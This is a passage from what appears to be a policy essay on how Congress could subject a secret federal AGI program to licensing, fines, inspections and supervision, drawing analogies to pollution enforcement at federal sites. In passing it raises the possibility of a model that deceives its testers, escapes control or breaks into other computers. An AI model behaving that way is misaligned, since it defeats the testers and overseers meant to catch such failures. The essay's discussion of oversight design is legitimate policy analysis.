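| Can the regulator sue the program? | No | No wording would satisfy the Justice Department, but Congress could let states and citizens sue instead |
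| Can a state apply its own AI law? | No | Federal agencies must obey state AI safety requirements, including permits, inspections and penalties |

A drafter who wanted to add only a few words might include federal agencies in the definition of "person". This would make clear that the license requirement applied to the program. It would probably also let the regulator impose its own fines, since OLC accepted a similar definition in the Clean Air Act, and it would help states and citizens, especially since *Kirtz*.

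But defining "person" to include the federal government may not settle every question. When the Supreme Court ruled against Ohio, RCRA's subchapter on underground tanks already defined "person" to include "the United States Government", as the opinion reprinted by Environmental Law Reporter shows. Justice Souter cited it as an example of Congress changing the word's meaning for a whole part of a statute. The government was still disputing fines over tanks in 1999, and Congress added an explicit waiver for them in 2005. Copying the explicit wording of the 1992 Act would be safer.

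Explicit wording has limits too. OLC approved EPA's air pollution fines only because the President could review them. If the AI statute barred the President from reviewing the regulator's decision, the Justice Department would probably call that unconstitutional. A stop order against the program would raise the same objection. Congress could instead require the President to give written reasons for overruling the regulator and send them to congressional committees. OLC's opinions do not address such a requirement, but it seems more likely to survive because it would leave the decision with the President.

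Congress would also have to decide whether the President could exempt the program from the statute. Without an exemption clause, a court might have to enforce the license requirement even in a real emergency. A clause copied from the pollution laws would let the President exempt the program every year by finding that the exemption was in the country's "paramount interest", and a President who had started a national race to AGI would easily reach that finding. A shorter exemption that lapsed unless Congress renewed it would limit the President more.

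The statute could forbid agencies from reimbursing contractors for unlicensed-training fines, even if an official had ordered the training in writing. Contractors would then have a reason to refuse such an order.

### Where the comparison with pollution fails

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) criticizes the habit of using nuclear analogies in AI policy. The same caution applies to legal analogies, many of which come from nuclear weapons plants. The doctrines about who may sue the government would apply to AI because they do not depend on what the government is doing, but the practical experience of enforcing pollution law transfers less well.

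People outside a site can often measure its pollution, as when a state places an air monitor beyond the fence or tests the river downstream. That is why the Air Force kept environmental data from Area 51 secret. An AI model may be unsafe without producing anything outsiders can measure. To find out whether it deceives its testers or could help someone make a biological weapon, an inspector usually needs access to the model, the test results or the people who ran the tests. Outsiders could see some failures, such as the model breaking into another organization's computers, but only after part of the harm had happened.

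State AI laws deal with this problem partly by requiring developers to disclose information. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a New York developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new model. Disclosure works poorly for a secret program, which may not deploy its model publicly and would classify much of what it learned. A federal statute would need to let inspectors with security clearances enter the site before training finished.

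Secrecy could matter more for AI than immunity from fines. Even if Congress waived immunity completely, a plaintiff could still lose because the evidence was a state secret, as the Area 51 workers did. Private plaintiffs would have trouble even before secrecy came up, because a federal court will not hear a case unless the plaintiff can show a specific injury. Neighbors who breathe turbine exhaust can show how it affects them, but a person who fears that a model inside a federal laboratory will one day escape control has a much harder time proving an injury. Congress can authorize citizens to sue over AI safety, but it cannot remove this constitutional requirement.

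Fines are also less useful when a single failure could be disastrous. Pollution damage is often serious, but it can usually be repaired at least in part. The Energy Department expects to spend about $17 billion on the cleanup at Paducah and finish in 2065, according to ABC News. If an AI model helped cause a pandemic, or a foreign government copied it, much less of the harm could be undone. A fine collected two years later would do little more than move money between government accounts.

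Punitive fines could still help with smaller violations that come before a disaster, such as skipping a safety test or hiding its result. If the regulator could detect these, regular fines might make managers more careful. For the disaster itself, being able to stop a training run in advance is more useful than punishing the program afterward.

The 1976 permit cases are a closer precedent than the Fernald decision because an AI license would deliberately give the regulator the power to shut down a federal installation, which worried the Supreme Court in *Hancock v. Train*. Kentucky lost that case because the Clean Air Act did not clearly require federal installations to get state permits. Courts and government lawyers would probably demand wording at least as clear as the Court required there before applying an AI license requirement to a federal agency.

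The President would also be more likely to intervene on behalf of an AGI program than an ordinary polluter. EPA's fines against other agencies depend on the President having an opportunity to intervene, but a dispute over a few drums of solvent at an Army depot will rarely reach the White House. A national AGI program would have the President's attention from the start. If the regulator fined the program or ordered it to stop, the appeal would go to the same President who had ordered it to move quickly. The EPA model would therefore be much weaker here than its modest record on ordinary pollution suggests.

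Some of the program would remain visible, because a gas plant produces smoke, noise and permit applications. People worried about the AI might sue over the turbines because they had no other way to challenge the program. The U.S. Department of Justice would presumably object on national security grounds, as it did in the xAI case. Such suits could slow the program, but they would be a poor substitute for AI safety law, because a judge in an air pollution case can order the operator to install better filters or turn off the turbines but has no authority to ask what the computers are training.

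### The argument for supervision inside the government

Someone who favors presidential control could accept all these differences and still conclude that courts should stay out. The constitutional argument for this view comes from OLC, which holds that the President should settle disputes among subordinates. The practical argument is an inference from how courts and agencies have behaved, but it is somewhat persuasive.

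The President can see classified test results and stop a training run the same day, while a lawsuit can take years, as at Hanford, or end without a ruling on the alleged violation, as at Area 51. Judges are also not AI experts, and a mistaken injunction could let a rival country reach AGI first. On this view, the President is the right person to weigh safety against defense because he or she answers to voters for both.

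Inspectors general, who investigate federal departments from within, could examine the program without making its secrets public. Congress could hold closed hearings, require reports and cut off the program's money. Cutting off money would constrain the program more than any fine, since an agency that can continue after a fine still needs money to run a data center.

Past pollution cases give this view some support. At Red Hill and Vieques, public pressure seems to have done more than the courts to change the military's plans.

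But in both places the public knew what had gone wrong. A secret AI program could come close to disaster without anyone outside hearing about it. Inspectors general can investigate and recommend changes, but they cannot order a program to stop. The President can dismiss them, and the Secretary of Defense can block some of their audits on national security grounds but must then explain why to Congress. Congress could learn of a problem late, and the multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended would give it fewer regular chances to withhold money.

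The government's record of supervising itself is also discouraging. Before 1992, federal sites obeyed pollution law less often than private companies did, though a lack of fines may not have been the reason. The nuclear weapons program had presidential priority, secrecy and internal supervision, and it contaminated the sites at Fernald, Hanford and Paducah. A federal AGI program would probably have the same three features.

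Presidential control is better suited to stopping a program quickly when the President wants it stopped. It offers little protection when the President wants the program to continue despite a warning, which is when an outside enforcer is most useful. That outsider could be an inspector rather than a judge or a member of the public. Congress could give state or federal inspectors with security clearances the kind of access that Nevada officials had at Groom Lake, and require them to report violations to congressional committees as well as to the President. The objection to lawsuits between agencies would not stop these inspectors, because they would not need to sue anyone. But they would have to rely on someone else to act on the dangers they reported.
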